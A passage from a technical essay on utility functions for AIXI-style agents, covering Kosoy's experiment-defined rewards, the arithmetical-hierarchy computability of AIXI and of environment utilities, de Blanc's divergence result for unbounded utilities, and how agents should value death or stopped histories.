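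Kosoy proves that every reward function of this kind has a corresponding experiment, which consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment and a rule for scoring the resulting history. The expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, every such experiment with bounded scores defines a continuous and affine reward function.

To see what this allows, imagine two people in separate rooms, each either well or ill. The agent can open only one door, and the other then locks forever. Suppose the agent wants as many of them as possible to be well. It can choose a door at random and score 2 if the person inside is well and 0 if they are ill. The expected score is

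1/2 × 2 × P(first is well) + 1/2 × 2 × P(second is well)

which is the expected number of people who are well. This number is therefore a permissible reward.

A reward that depends only on the environment cannot capture equality between the two people. Suppose that in one world a hidden coin flip makes both people well or both ill, while in another it decides which one of them is well. In both worlds, opening either door reveals a well person with probability 1/2, so the two worlds are the same environment. R therefore has to give them the same reward, although the two people are always equally well off in the first world and never in the second. Kosoy observes that with two actions and two percepts, the one-step instrumental states form a square whose axes are the probabilities of a given percept after each action. The first world is an even mixture of the two corners on one diagonal, and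 the second is an even mixture of the two corners on the other, so both are at the centre of the square.

The square root of the number of well people also fails. Its average is 1/2 × √2 ≈ 0.71 in the first world and 1 in the second. An agent that could open both doors could observe the difference, so its reward could depend on it.

An experiment can damage the thing it measures. Kosoy imagines a paperclip-making agent that operates levers on a closed box. The agent can open a shutter to see what it has made, but this sets off machinery inside the box that ruins the paperclips. To have many paperclips, it must leave the shutter closed most of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) also studies reinforcement learning without assuming that an agent can always observe its rewards.

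Kosoy proves that in some settings an agent can learn to do almost as well as if it had known the environment from the start. The difference per step shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the difference shrinks roughly like the cube root of (1 − γ) × ln(1/(1 − γ)). For rewards the agent can perceive, Kosoy's corresponding bound has a square root instead, so it shrinks faster.

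The proof requires finitely many states and an agent that can always see which state it is in, though not what that state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight may see which are gold and which are silver but have to weigh them to find out which metal is heavier. The proof also requires that the experiments have a bounded expected length and that there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never recover from.

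Death is usually a trap. In the simplest version, a dead agent receives the same special percept forever, so every world after its death is the same instrumental state and has the same reward. Kosoy gives the example of a robot bodyguard that can stop an assassin's bullets only with its own body. Once the robot is destroyed, its reward is the same whether or not the person survives, because it can't distinguish the two outcomes, just as it can't distinguish the empty and inhabited programs.

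Kosoy considers several ways around this. The agent might expect to keep watching the world as a "ghost" that can no longer act, but Kosoy finds this too fragile to rely on. It might consult an adviser who knows which irreversible actions are worth taking, though Kosoy leaves proving that this works to future research. Or the designers could allow unobservable rewards and give up the guarantee that the agent can learn to do well.

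The same choice arises with the colonists on Yudkowsky's spaceship. Once they are out of contact, no experiment can show whether they are thriving or starving, so a reward that depends only on the current instrumental state is the same in both cases. An agent that still cares about them needs a utility function outside Kosoy's class and has to rely on its prior to judge how they are doing.

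## How computable such utilities and their agents are

An agent that cares about colonists it can no longer contact has to work out their welfare in each candidate program and combine the results with its beliefs. AIXI is incomputable even when it only adds up rewards, and Wyeth conjectures that caring about the environment does not make it any less computable.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

Some incomputable questions are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a condition that a computer can check. "Program p halts" means that there is a number n such that p has halted after n steps, and questions of this form belong to the class Σ₁. "Program p runs forever" means that for every n, p is still running after n steps, which puts it in the class Π₁. A question that begins "there is … for every …" belongs to Σ₂,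 one that begins "for every … there is …" belongs to Π₂, and so on. (Σ and Π are labels, not sums and products.) The class Δₙ contains the questions that have both a Σₙ and a Πₙ form.

Each question below can be asked about any deterministic program that simulates a distant town. The last column gives the class of the utility function that is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

| Question about the town | Class | Utility function |
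|---|---|---|
| Is there a famine within the program's first million steps? | Δ₁ | Computable |
| Does a supply ship ever arrive? | Σ₁ | Lower semicomputable |
| Is the town free of famine forever? | Π₁ | Upper semicomputable |
| Does a ship arrive, and is there never a famine? | Δ₂ | Limit computable |
| Does help eventually follow every famine? | Π₂ | Not limit computable |

For the fourth question, a computer can guess "no" until a ship arrives, then switch to "yes", and switch back to "no" for good if a famine occurs. For the last question, no such series of guesses works for every program. Each further level requires a halting oracle for the level below.

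### Where AIXI stands

Leike and Hutter (2017) argue in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that a theoretical ideal for intelligent agents should be limit computable, because an ideal that no ordinary computer can approximate is useless in practice. Whether AIXI is limit computable depends partly on how one defines the value of a policy.

Hutter's original definition of value adds up the rewards of the first m steps, weights each total by the probability that the history reaches step m, and lets m grow without limit. If a candidate environment ends early, the rewards it has already given don't count. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another brings a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further rewards. The original definition gives the first action a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second.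 Leike and Hutter prefer a recursive definition, which weights each reward by the probability of receiving it and leads the agent to choose the first action.

The recursive definition is also easier to compute. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so a computer can approximate the best total from below. The value after a given history is that total divided by the probability of the history, so it is limit computable. Under the original definition, looking further ahead can also reduce the total, because more candidate environments may have stopped, and this puts the value one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

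Choosing the best action is another level harder to compute because actions can tie. Suppose a computer's estimates of two actions' values converge to the true values. If the true values differ, the better action eventually stays ahead. If they are equal, the lead may keep switching forever, and the computer may never be able to tell that the actions are tied. An agent that tolerates a small loss can avoid this problem by keeping its current choice until the other action's estimate is ahead by more than some fixed margin. It then switches actions only finitely many times.

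Leike and Hutter's results below are for discounted rewards and an infinite lifetime. A problem is Σ₁-hard if a solution to it would also solve every Σ₁ problem, including the halting problem. It is Π₂-hard if a solution would also solve every Π₂ problem.

| Agent | Best policy | Policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true environment, which never stops | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
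| AIXI, original value | Δ₄, Π₂-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |

In their earlier paper, Leike and Hutter show that a finite lifetime brings the original definition down to the same levels as the recursive one.

No version of AIXI is computable, whatever the reference machine. To prove this, Leike and Hutter suppose that some algorithm computes AIXI's policy. A computable environment could then run this algorithm and give reward 0 as long as the agent does what the algorithm predicts, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. Since the algorithm predicts AIXI correctly, AIXI receives 0 at every step and learns to expect almost nothing from continuing. But AIXI gives this environment some positive weight w, and every percept is consistent with it, so deviating is always worth at least w. Eventually AIXI expects less than w from continuing and deviates, which contradicts the assumption that the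 algorithm computes its policy.

The other bounds are looser. Leike and Hutter prove the hardness results for AIXI only for reference machines that they construct for the purpose, and it is open whether the results hold for all machines. It is also open whether the best policy under the recursive definition is limit computable, since Σ₁-hardness does not rule this out. They prove that the best policy for one specially built environment is Π₂-hard and therefore not limit computable, but the proof depends on exact ties between two actions, which the other environments in AIXI's mixture might break. Wyeth lists sharper bounds as an open problem.

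### Rating a history that breaks off

Since the utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter study are defined on infinite histories, they have to decide how to rate a history that breaks off. Their solution is the Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that do not add up properly. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the history's utility is guaranteed to be at least b. A history that breaks off counts only if every continuation has a utility of at least b. The integral therefore equals an ordinary expected value in which each broken-off history has the utility of its worst continuation.

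Suppose the agent sends two parcels, and its utility is 0.4 for one letter of thanks and 1 for two. A candidate environment certainly returns a letter for the first parcel, and then stops with probability 1/2. If it goes on, the second parcel brings a letter with probability 1/2. A utility of at least 0.4 is guaranteed from the start, and a utility above 0.4 has probability 1/4. The integral is therefore

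0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.55

If a history stops after the first letter, its worst continuation contains no second letter and so has utility 0.4. The ordinary expected value is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.55 as well.

The same number is the lowest expected utility among all the complete probability distributions that divide the missing probability among possible continuations. The agent thus assumes the worst about whatever its candidates fail to predict. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

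If 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation for AIXI's discounted reward sum gives 0 at every step, and the Choquet integral agrees with the recursive definition of value. The two can disagree if 0 is not a possible reward, as in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment stops with probability 1/2 before giving the reward. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3 if nothing follows a stop. But the smallest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation after a stop gives 1 at every later step, and the Choquet integral for action 2 is 4/3. Whether the agent chooses action 2 therefore depends on how it interprets a stop.

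Wyeth and Hutter's main computability result, Theorem 16, covers utility functions that are non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. If the environment is lower semicomputable, so is the Choquet value of the best policy. The value of any particular policy is also lower semicomputable if the policy and environment together produce histories with lower semicomputable probabilities.

This is because, for any threshold b, a computer can search for finite histories after which every continuation has a utility above b. There are infinitely many continuations, but only finitely many actions and percepts are possible at each step. By Kőnig's lemma, a theorem about infinite trees, the computer can therefore confirm any history that meets this condition by searching to some finite depth. As the search continues, the list of confirmed histories only grows, and so do the lower bounds on their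 probabilities. Repeating the search for more and more thresholds approximates the integral from below. To approximate the value of the best policy, the computer does this for more and more policies and keeps the highest result so far.

The theorem can fail when rewards are negative, because stopping may then be better than the worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter add that the theorem does not directly improve Leike and Hutter's result for near-optimal agents, which needs only a limit computable value. The theorem is useful for proving that AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, converges to the ideal agent.

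### Splitting the value by environment

Theorem 16 applies to history utilities. Converting an environment utility into its induced history utility ū usually does not make the theorem applicable, because the division in Bayes' rule means that ū need not be lower semicomputable, and the bet on a coin's bias shows that ū need not be continuous.

Wyeth suggests splitting the expected value by environment instead, and asks for a proof that the extra argument makes AIXI no less computable. The following argument carries out this suggestion, but it is not a published proof. Number the candidates ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, and write u(i, h) for the utility of history h in candidate νᵢ. Within a single candidate, u(i, h) is an ordinary history utility, so Theorem 16 applies to it. Let Vᵢ(π) be the resulting value of policy π in νᵢ. The overall value is

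V(π) = Σ wᵢ × Vᵢ(π), summing over all i

where wᵢ is the prior weight of νᵢ. At stage k, a computer can take the first k candidates, multiply its current lower bounds on wᵢ and Vᵢ(π), and add up the products. The total never decreases from one stage to the next, and it converges to V(π). At each stage it depends on only finitely many of the policy's choices, so the computer can also find the policy with the highest total so far. These maxima approximate the value of the best policy from below.

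The argument uses four conditions:

- The utility u(i, h) is never negative, so another candidate cannot lower the total and the order of summation does not matter.
- The utility is bounded, so the total is finite.
- Within each candidate, the utility is continuous in the history, so a best policy exists.
- A single algorithm takes i and h as input and approximates u(i, h) from below. In other words, u is lower semicomputable uniformly in i.

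The same calculation works after the agent has begun to act. For each possible next action, the computer approximates the total over histories that begin with the actual history and that action. Dividing this total by the mixture's probability for the percepts so far gives the action's value, which is therefore limit computable. Leike and Hutter's argument about ties then gives a best policy in Δ₃. If the agent accepts a loss of at most ε/2 at the next step, ε/4 at the one after, and so on, it stays within ε of the best value, and some policy that does this is in Δ₂.

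Leike and Hutter found the same levels for AIXI with recursive value, so Wyeth's conjecture is correct under the four conditions. Much lower upper bounds could not hold for all such utilities, because AIXI's discounted reward sum is one of them.

### Why one algorithm must cover every environment

It is not enough for u(i, h) to be computable for each i separately. As a counterexample, let A be any set of positive whole numbers, however complicated. Candidate i has weight 4^(−i) and begins by printing i ones and then a zero, which tells the agent which candidate it is in. The agent then answers 1 to say that i belongs to A, or 0 to say that it doesn't. The agent's utility is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

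For any particular i, the utility is trivial to compute, because a program only has to store one bit about A. But the best policy answers correctly for every i, so anyone who could compute it could determine every member of A. Near-optimal policies are no easier to compute. After i has been revealed, a wrong answer lowers utility by a full unit, so a policy that always stays within 1/2 of the best never answers wrongly.

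The values of policies also encode the set A. The value of always answering 1 is the sum of 4^(−i) over all i in A, so the i-th base-4 digit after the point is 1 if i is in A and 0 otherwise. For example, if A contains only 1 and 3, the value is 1/4 + 1/64, or 0.101 in base 4. The arithmetical hierarchy contains only countably many sets, so for most choices of A, neither the best policy nor this value is at any level of the hierarchy.

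The fourth condition rules out such cases, since an algorithm that approximated this u for every i could compute A. In practice, designers must state a general rule for evaluating environments and cannot treat infinitely many environments as separate cases, even if each one is simple.

### Utilities that depend only on behaviour

A utility u(i, h) that may differ between programs that behave alike is a program utility, and it can easily be computable. One example checks whether a certain part of the program's hidden tape contains only zeros after a million steps. Requiring computability restricts extensional utilities much more.

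In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide whether a program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if a distant town has a working post and 0 if not, judged by the percepts the environment would return. An algorithm that computed this utility to within 0.1 would decide a property of the environment's behaviour, which Rice's theorem rules out, so the utility is not computable.

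Lower semicomputability is a weaker requirement, but it also excludes some natural utilities. In the example of the hatch that may hide a suffering being, suppose the utility is 1 if opening the hatch has exactly zero probability of revealing a being, and 0 otherwise. For any program p, we can build an environment where an agent that opens the hatch sees "empty" with probability 0.9. The rest of the time, the environment runs p and shows a being if p halts. The utility is therefore 1 if p runs forever and 0 if it halts. An algorithm that approximated the utility from below would eventually output a value above 1/2 if p runs forever, but never if p halts. Running this algorithm alongside p would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

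The general form of this argument comes from the Rice–Shapiro theorem. Suppose one of AIXI's candidate environments, ν′, gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as another candidate, ν, does, for all actions. Then the theorem implies that a lower semicomputable extensional utility is at least as high in ν′ as in ν for the same finite history h. This result is again derived from the definitions.

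To prove it, suppose u(ν, h) is greater than some fraction q, while u(ν′, h) is less than q. For any program p, we can build an environment that approximates the probabilities of ν from below while p is running, and switches to approximating those of ν′ if p halts. The approximations never have to decrease, because ν′ assigns at least as much probability as ν everywhere. The resulting environment is ν if p runs forever and ν′ if p halts. Confirming that the utility exceeds q would therefore confirm that p never halts, which no algorithm can do for every program that runs forever.

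If u is computable and extensional, the result applies to both u and −u, so the utility cannot change when ν′ replaces ν. For any two environments in which h can occur, there is a third that gives each beginning of h the smaller of their two probabilities and gives every other sequence of percepts zero. Both original environments assign every sequence at least as much probability as the third does, so h has the same utility in all three. A computable extensional utility therefore depends only on the history and is solipsistic in Wyeth's sense.

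The difficulty comes from candidate environments that may stop. If an environment never stops, a computer can calculate the probability of seeing "empty" to any accuracy, because the lower bounds on the probabilities of all possible percepts eventually add up to almost 1. But no algorithm can determine which environments never stop.

Designers can often rephrase a utility to make it lower semicomputable. For example, they can use the probability of finding the compartment empty instead of requiring a zero probability of finding a being. In an environment that never stops, this equals 1 minus the probability of finding anything else, so any chance that a being is there still lowers the utility. If the environment may stop, the missing probability also lowers the utility, in line with the pessimism of the Choquet integral.

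A utility function that covers the whole future needs a further change to be lower semicomputable. Suppose the utility is 1 if the compartment would be empty every time the agent opened it, however often. An environment could show "empty" while some program p runs and a being once p halts. The utility would then be 1 only if p never halts, so it is not lower semicomputable either, although the environment never stops. The designers could instead add up, over all n, 2^(−n) times the probability that the first n inspections all show "empty". This sum is lower semicomputable, but it gives very little weight to the distant future.

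### Utilities at higher levels

An agent with a finite lifetime can also have a utility function that is not lower semicomputable. Suppose the agent lives for m steps and a single algorithm produces bounded guesses that converge to u(i, h) for each i and h. The guesses may rise and fall, and the utilities may be negative. If each guess is multiplied by the current estimates of wᵢ and νᵢ(h), the sum of the products converges to the value of the policy. Including more candidates over time does not prevent convergence, because the weights of all candidates add up to at most 1. The value is therefore limit computable, and so is a near-optimal policy.

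Such an agent could care whether the town stays free of famine forever, or whether the probability of finding a being is exactly zero. If it cares whether help eventually follows every famine, the same argument with a halting oracle puts a near-optimal policy in Δ₃. The levels of uncomputability of the utility and of AIXI's beliefs do not add together, since a utility in Δ₂ leaves the near-optimal agent in Δ₂, and one in Δ₃ raises it only to Δ₃. This too is a derivation, not a published theorem.

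Wyeth and Hutter planned to study utility functions at higher levels of the hierarchy. In June 2026 Wyeth announced some groundwork for this, *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, also written with Hutter. It is an introduction to classifying functions that both take and return real numbers. This matters for AIXI because calculating a value means adding and multiplying incomputable real numbers. By mid-August 2026 Wyeth had not announced a sequel on the utility functions.

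In *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026), Wyeth proves that a mixture of all computable measures can be limit computable, contrary to a conjecture by Hutter and Andrej Muchnik. None of the candidates in such a mixture can stop, so a utility function might not need to rate broken-off histories. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that compute measures, so Wyeth converts every program into one that computes a measure.

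The conversion treats the program's outputs as increasingly narrow bounds on the probability of each sequence. It accepts new bounds as long as they are consistent with some measure. If the program produces inconsistent bounds or gets stuck, a fixed rule fills in the remaining probabilities. The conversion leaves programs that already compute a measure unchanged. It is only limit computable, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program that seems stuck will eventually produce another bound.

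Wyeth's proof covers sequences without actions. Like the kind of mixture AIXI uses, the new mixture beats every computable predictor in the long run, but the older kind predicts better on some sequences. The probability of the next symbol is limit computable for both. Wyeth expects that basing AIXI on the new mixture would simplify its mathematics by removing finite histories. The Choquet integral would then reduce to an ordinary expected value, and the choice between pessimism and a chance of death would no longer arise.

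### Whether utilities need to be computable at all

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that an agent only needs to compute expected values. He questions the usual picture, in which a utility function takes a complete description of a world and returns a number, and a realistic agent must be able to compute that number.

The main example is a button that someone may press on any day, forever. An agent assigns utility 1 to worlds in which someone eventually presses it and 0 to the others. No algorithm can compute this utility from an endless record of days, because if nobody has pressed the button so far, somebody still might. But the agent's expectations can be easy to calculate. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will ever press the button, and that otherwise someone presses it each day with probability 1/2 until it has been pressed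 once. The expected utility starts at 0.9. After three days without a press, it is

(0.9 × 1/8) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8) ≈ 0.53

Demski therefore favours the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns probabilities and values directly to events rather than deriving the values from the utilities of complete worlds.

This is a good objection to requiring computable utilities, but splitting the value by environment requires weaker conditions. The button utility is lower semicomputable, because a computer can start with a guess of 0 and change it to 1 if the button is pressed. The utility is not continuous, so a best policy may not exist if there is a reason to delay, but a computer can still approximate the expected utility of a given computable policy from below. Computable utilities would not give AIXI computable expectations either. For example, it is easy to check whether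 the first percept is a letter, but the probability of this under ξ is in general only lower semicomputable.

An agent that only computes expectations can still act as if it had a utility function over complete histories, though it may be unable to compute that function. Suppose its expected values are bounded, and each equals the average of the values it might have after the next percept. By the martingale convergence theorem, these values converge along almost every infinite history, and their limits form a history utility with exactly those expectations. In the example, the limit is 1 if someone presses the button and 0 if nobody does. Like the doctor's table, such expectations do not show which part comes from the agent's values and which from its beliefs. An explicit environment argument was meant to solve this problem. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, too, the same preferences usually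 fit many combinations of probabilities and values.

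## Limits on the range of the utility: unbounded totals and lives worse than nothing

The argument for approximating an agent's expected utility one environment at a time assumed that utilities are bounded and never negative. Some common moral views violate these conditions. If a world's value is the total welfare of everyone in it, that value has no upper limit, because there could always be more people. And if some lives are so bad that it would be better if nobody lived them, a world containing only such lives should rank below an empty one.

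### Why an unbounded total has no expected value

The problem with unbounded utilities goes back to *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007). The agent in this paper chooses a number as input to an unknown function and gets utility from the function's output, also a number. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far, and each has a positive probability. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, no untried input has an expected utility, because the sum over hypotheses contains infinitely many terms of size 1 or more. A computable utility function therefore has expected values if and only if it is bounded.

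De Blanc later extended this result to agents that interact with an environment, as AIXI does. If a computer can find perceptions with arbitrarily high guaranteed utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it can also find perceptions with arbitrarily low utility, every policy's expected utility is undefined. This is true after any finite history, so more experience does not solve the problem.

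The proof does not depend on AIXI's particular weights. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc constructs environments whose utilities grow as fast as B, while their probabilities stay at or above 1/f(n) for some computable function f, so utility times probability is at least 1 infinitely often. Even a much steeper prior, such as one that gives program i a weight proportional to 2^(−2^i), would not solve the problem.

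De Blanc points out that the theorem does not cover utilities that depend on more than perceptions, though it might generalise. With AIXI's weights, a shorter argument covers environment utilities too. Suppose the utility has no upper limit, and a computer can confirm that an environment's utility exceeds a given number. For each n, take the first environment that a systematic search finds with a utility above 2^n. To describe it, we need the search procedure, which takes some fixed number of bits c, and the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits. The environment's weight is therefore at least about 2^(−c)/n², and it adds at least

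2^(−c) × 2^n / n²

to the expected utility. If c is 100, this term passes 1 at n = 114 and then nearly doubles each time n goes up by one.

A plain sum of welfare over all beings has no expected value under a universal prior. A short program can print the percepts seen so far and then simulate 2^n happy beings, and a program of about the same length can simulate 2^n miserable ones. The expected-value sum therefore contains larger and larger terms of both signs and does not converge.

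Comparing two policies by adding up only the differences between them cancels out the worlds that ignore the agent's actions, but these differences also grow without limit in both directions. Some slightly longer programs create 2^n happy beings only if the agent sends a parcel, and others only if it keeps one.

De Blanc suggests that an uncomputable utility function might escape the theorem, such as one that assigns each sequence of perceptions its Kolmogorov complexity. This works if program number i has probability proportional to 2^(−i), as in de Blanc's sample prior, but not with AIXI's weights. For each k, 2^k environments, one for each string of k bits, print their string and then only zeros. Up to a constant factor, each has a weight of at least 2^(−k)/k², and at least half have complexity of roughly k or more. Together they contribute about k × 1/k² = 1/k, and the sum over all k,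 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit.

De Blanc also mentions using fewer hypotheses. For instance, the agent could consider only worlds with at most some fixed number of beings. But it would then be certain that no larger world exists, and no observation could change its mind.

### Bounding the total

De Blanc thinks that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function. If W is total welfare, measured so that a good life counts as 1, one example is

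u = W / (|W| + 10¹⁰)

An empty world then has utility 0, and a world with ten billion good lives has utility 1/2. With 10²⁰ good lives, the utility is about 10⁻¹⁰ below its limit of 1.

An agent with this utility function turns down some gambles that look extremely good. Suppose it can either have 10²⁰ good lives for certain or accept a one-in-a-billion risk of an empty world to raise the number to 10³⁰. The extra lives raise expected utility by at most 10^(−10) and the risk lowers it by about 10^(−9), so the agent refuses. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory timid if it passes up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk.

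They also prove that a theory can avoid timidity only by being reckless or non-transitive. A reckless theory will risk any gain, however great, for a chance at something still greater, however small that chance is. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C but not A above C. Timidity is a drawback of bounded utilities, but every alternative has a drawback too.

A bounded function of the total also makes the value of helping someone depend on how many other people exist, even in galaxies the agent cannot affect. One more good life adds about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to the utility if there are 10¹⁰ others, but only about 10⁻³⁰ if there are 10²⁰. An agent that thinks the larger world is a million times more probable would still rather create one extra good life if the world is small than a trillion if the world is large. The function also flattens at the negative end, where 10²⁰ miserable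 lives are hardly better than 10³⁰.

### Discounting late or improbable welfare

Another option is to give less weight to welfare that occurs later in the program's computation, for example a weight of 0.99^t at step t. A program can start using at most one new cell of memory per step, so if welfare at each step is at most the number of cells in use, the weighted total is at most 9,900. But the value of a life then depends on when the program computes it. A life simulated 1,000 steps later than an otherwise identical one counts for about 1/23,000 as much. Two programs can simulate the same people with the same experiences and get different utilities because one is slower.

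The agent could instead ignore every program whose weight falls below some threshold. Only finitely many programs would remain, so the expected utility would be finite. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues against ignoring improbable states because an agent's choices then depend on how one describes the world. This problem arises with programs, since writing the result of a hidden coin flip into the code turns one program into two, each with half the weight. If the threshold lies between the original weight and half of it, the agent keeps the single program but ignores both of the two that replace it, although they describe the same possibilities.

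Barrington also objects that the agent becomes indifferent to how bad an excluded outcome is and how improbable it is. The agent that cannot tell the empty program from the inhabited one gives the suffering being a probability of 1/1,025. With a threshold of 1/1,000, it would never press the button that relieves the suffering, however terrible it was. It would also treat a probability of 1/1,025 the same as one in a trillion.

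### Weighting beings by how hard they are to find

A third approach counts every being but gives less weight to those that take more bits to locate. It comes from Wei Dai's proposal UDASSA (universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption), which Paul Christiano later developed. A being is specified by one program that runs the world and another that locates the being within it. If the locating program is b bits long, the being's welfare has weight 2^(−b). No locating program is the beginning of another, so the weights within a world add up to at most 1. The weighted total is therefore bounded if each being's welfare is bounded.

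Suppose, for example, that the beings are numbered. A simple code uses 1 bit for being 1, 3 bits each for beings 2 and 3, 5 bits each for beings 4 to 7, and so on. The total weights of these groups are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1 even if there are infinitely many beings. This is attractive because an ordinary sum over infinitely many beings usually has no finite value. The weights also follow the same rule as AIXI's beliefs.

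However, the number of bits it takes to find someone seems morally irrelevant. In this code, being 1,000 takes 19 bits and counts for 1/262,144 as much as being 1. Someone who lives beside a unique landmark may have a shorter description than an equally happy person on an empty plain, and the description lengths also depend on the reference machine. If a computer simulating a mind has wires twice as thick, the mind may take one bit less to locate and so count twice as much.

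A code that treats everyone equally avoids this favouritism, but it gives each of N beings a weight of 1/N, so the weighted total is their average welfare. Doubling the number of equally happy beings leaves this total unchanged, so the code is unsuitable for anyone who wanted to count total welfare.

### What a stop is worth

Some of AIXI's candidate environments may stop producing percepts, so designers also have to decide how good or bad it is for a history to end. Martin and colleagues interpret the probability that percepts stop as the agent's chance of death. They compare two definitions of death, in which a dead agent either receives no more percepts or receives the same "death percept" forever. If the death percept has a reward of 0, each policy has the same value under both definitions. An agent that receives no more percepts after death therefore acts as if death had a reward of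 0, although nobody explicitly chose that value.

The sign of the other rewards therefore matters. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its true environment will avoid certain death if rewards are never negative and some alternative is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it will seek certain death. An ordinary AIXI agent has to learn how dangerous its environment is. As long as it survives, the probability it assigns to dying on its current path tends to zero, whatever the true risk, though it may still believe that other actions would kill it.

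Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as ignorance and handle it with the Choquet integral. Another method, Solomonoff normalisation, roughly amounts to ignoring candidates that have stopped and scaling up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

In their "perilous" environment, the safe action gives reward 1, and the risky one gives reward 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With the reward at step t weighted by 2^(−t), always playing safe is worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always taking the risk is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so the agent plays safe.

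If we subtract 3 from every reward, the safe action gives −2 and the risky one gives −1. Always playing safe is then worth −2 and always taking the risk is worth −1 × 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent now prefers the risk. Subtracting a constant from every outcome's utility normally doesn't affect a choice, but here it does because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from. The safe policy loses 3 points, but the risky one loses only 1, because its expected lifetime, measured with the same weights, is 1/3.

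| Treatment of a stop | Safe | Risky | Safe, minus 3 | Risky, minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Worst continuation (Choquet integral) | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The preference does not reverse with the Choquet integral or normalisation, but normalisation prevents the reversal by leaving the danger out of the calculation altogether. The Choquet integral values a stop as if the worst possible rewards followed it, so stopping never has a higher value than continuing.

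Designers can also avoid the reversal by keeping the death interpretation and giving death an explicit value. If they lower the reward for being dead from 0 to −3 along with all the other rewards, the risky policy is worth −1/3 + 2/3 × (−3) = −7/3, and the agent chooses the safe policy again. Its choice depends on how death compares with the other outcomes, not on whether the rewards are positive or negative.

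### Ranking an empty future above a miserable one

The same comparison arises for whole worlds. Suppose we have a record of a world's events so far. The record might continue with good lives, continue with only miserable lives, or end because nothing else ever happens. Someone who thinks some lives are worse than none might give these futures utilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. If every possible continuation has a utility of either 0.9 or 0.1, the Choquet integral replaces the 0.5 with 0.1, the utility of the worst continuation.

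Changing the integral would not help if the utility must be lower semicomputable and depend only on the record. By the Rice–Shapiro argument, such a function cannot give a record that breaks off a higher utility than it gives any computable continuation of that record. However long the record has added nothing, miserable lives might still appear in it, and an approximation from below cannot be lowered to account for them.

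All three utilities in this example are positive, so adding a constant to remove negative numbers does not solve the problem. For a similar reason, Wyeth and Hutter's result that a policy's value is lower semicomputable can fail under the death interpretation when some rewards are negative. If rewards are never positive, one can typically approximate the value from above instead.

A program utility can avoid the restriction by using the steps of the computation as a clock. For example, the utility can start at 1 and lose 2^(−t) for each step t at which anyone is suffering. This utility is computable because later steps can change it only slightly. A program that stops before anyone suffers keeps its utility of 1. But this utility uses the same discounting as before, so suffering counts for less if the program computes it later.

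Designers can also give up lower semicomputability. The probability of a stop is the difference between two quantities that a computer can approximate from below, so it is limit computable. If the agent's lifetime is finite and its utilities are bounded, a near-optimal policy can therefore be limit computable even if the agent prefers a stop to misery. AIXI's framework can thus represent the view that some lives are worse than none, but the agent must rely on estimates that may fall as well as rise.

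### The monotonicity principle

A similar restriction appears in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel in which an agent's utility depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. Kosoy explains the theory in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Filan. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy whose worst expected utility over the set is highest. The Choquet integral also takes the worst expected utility over a set of distributions.

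In this theory, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. Both predictions give "on" a probability of at least 0.2 and "off" a probability of at least 0.1, so the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most the sum of these, 0.3.

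The calculation gives an upper limit but no lower limit above zero. The agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it is not, because any description of the universe may leave out finer details. Kosoy gives the example of unknown structures below the level of quantum fields that encode "lots of suffering humans". An agent that prepares for the worst case must assume that such a program is running whatever the agent does, so wanting the program not to run can't influence its choices.

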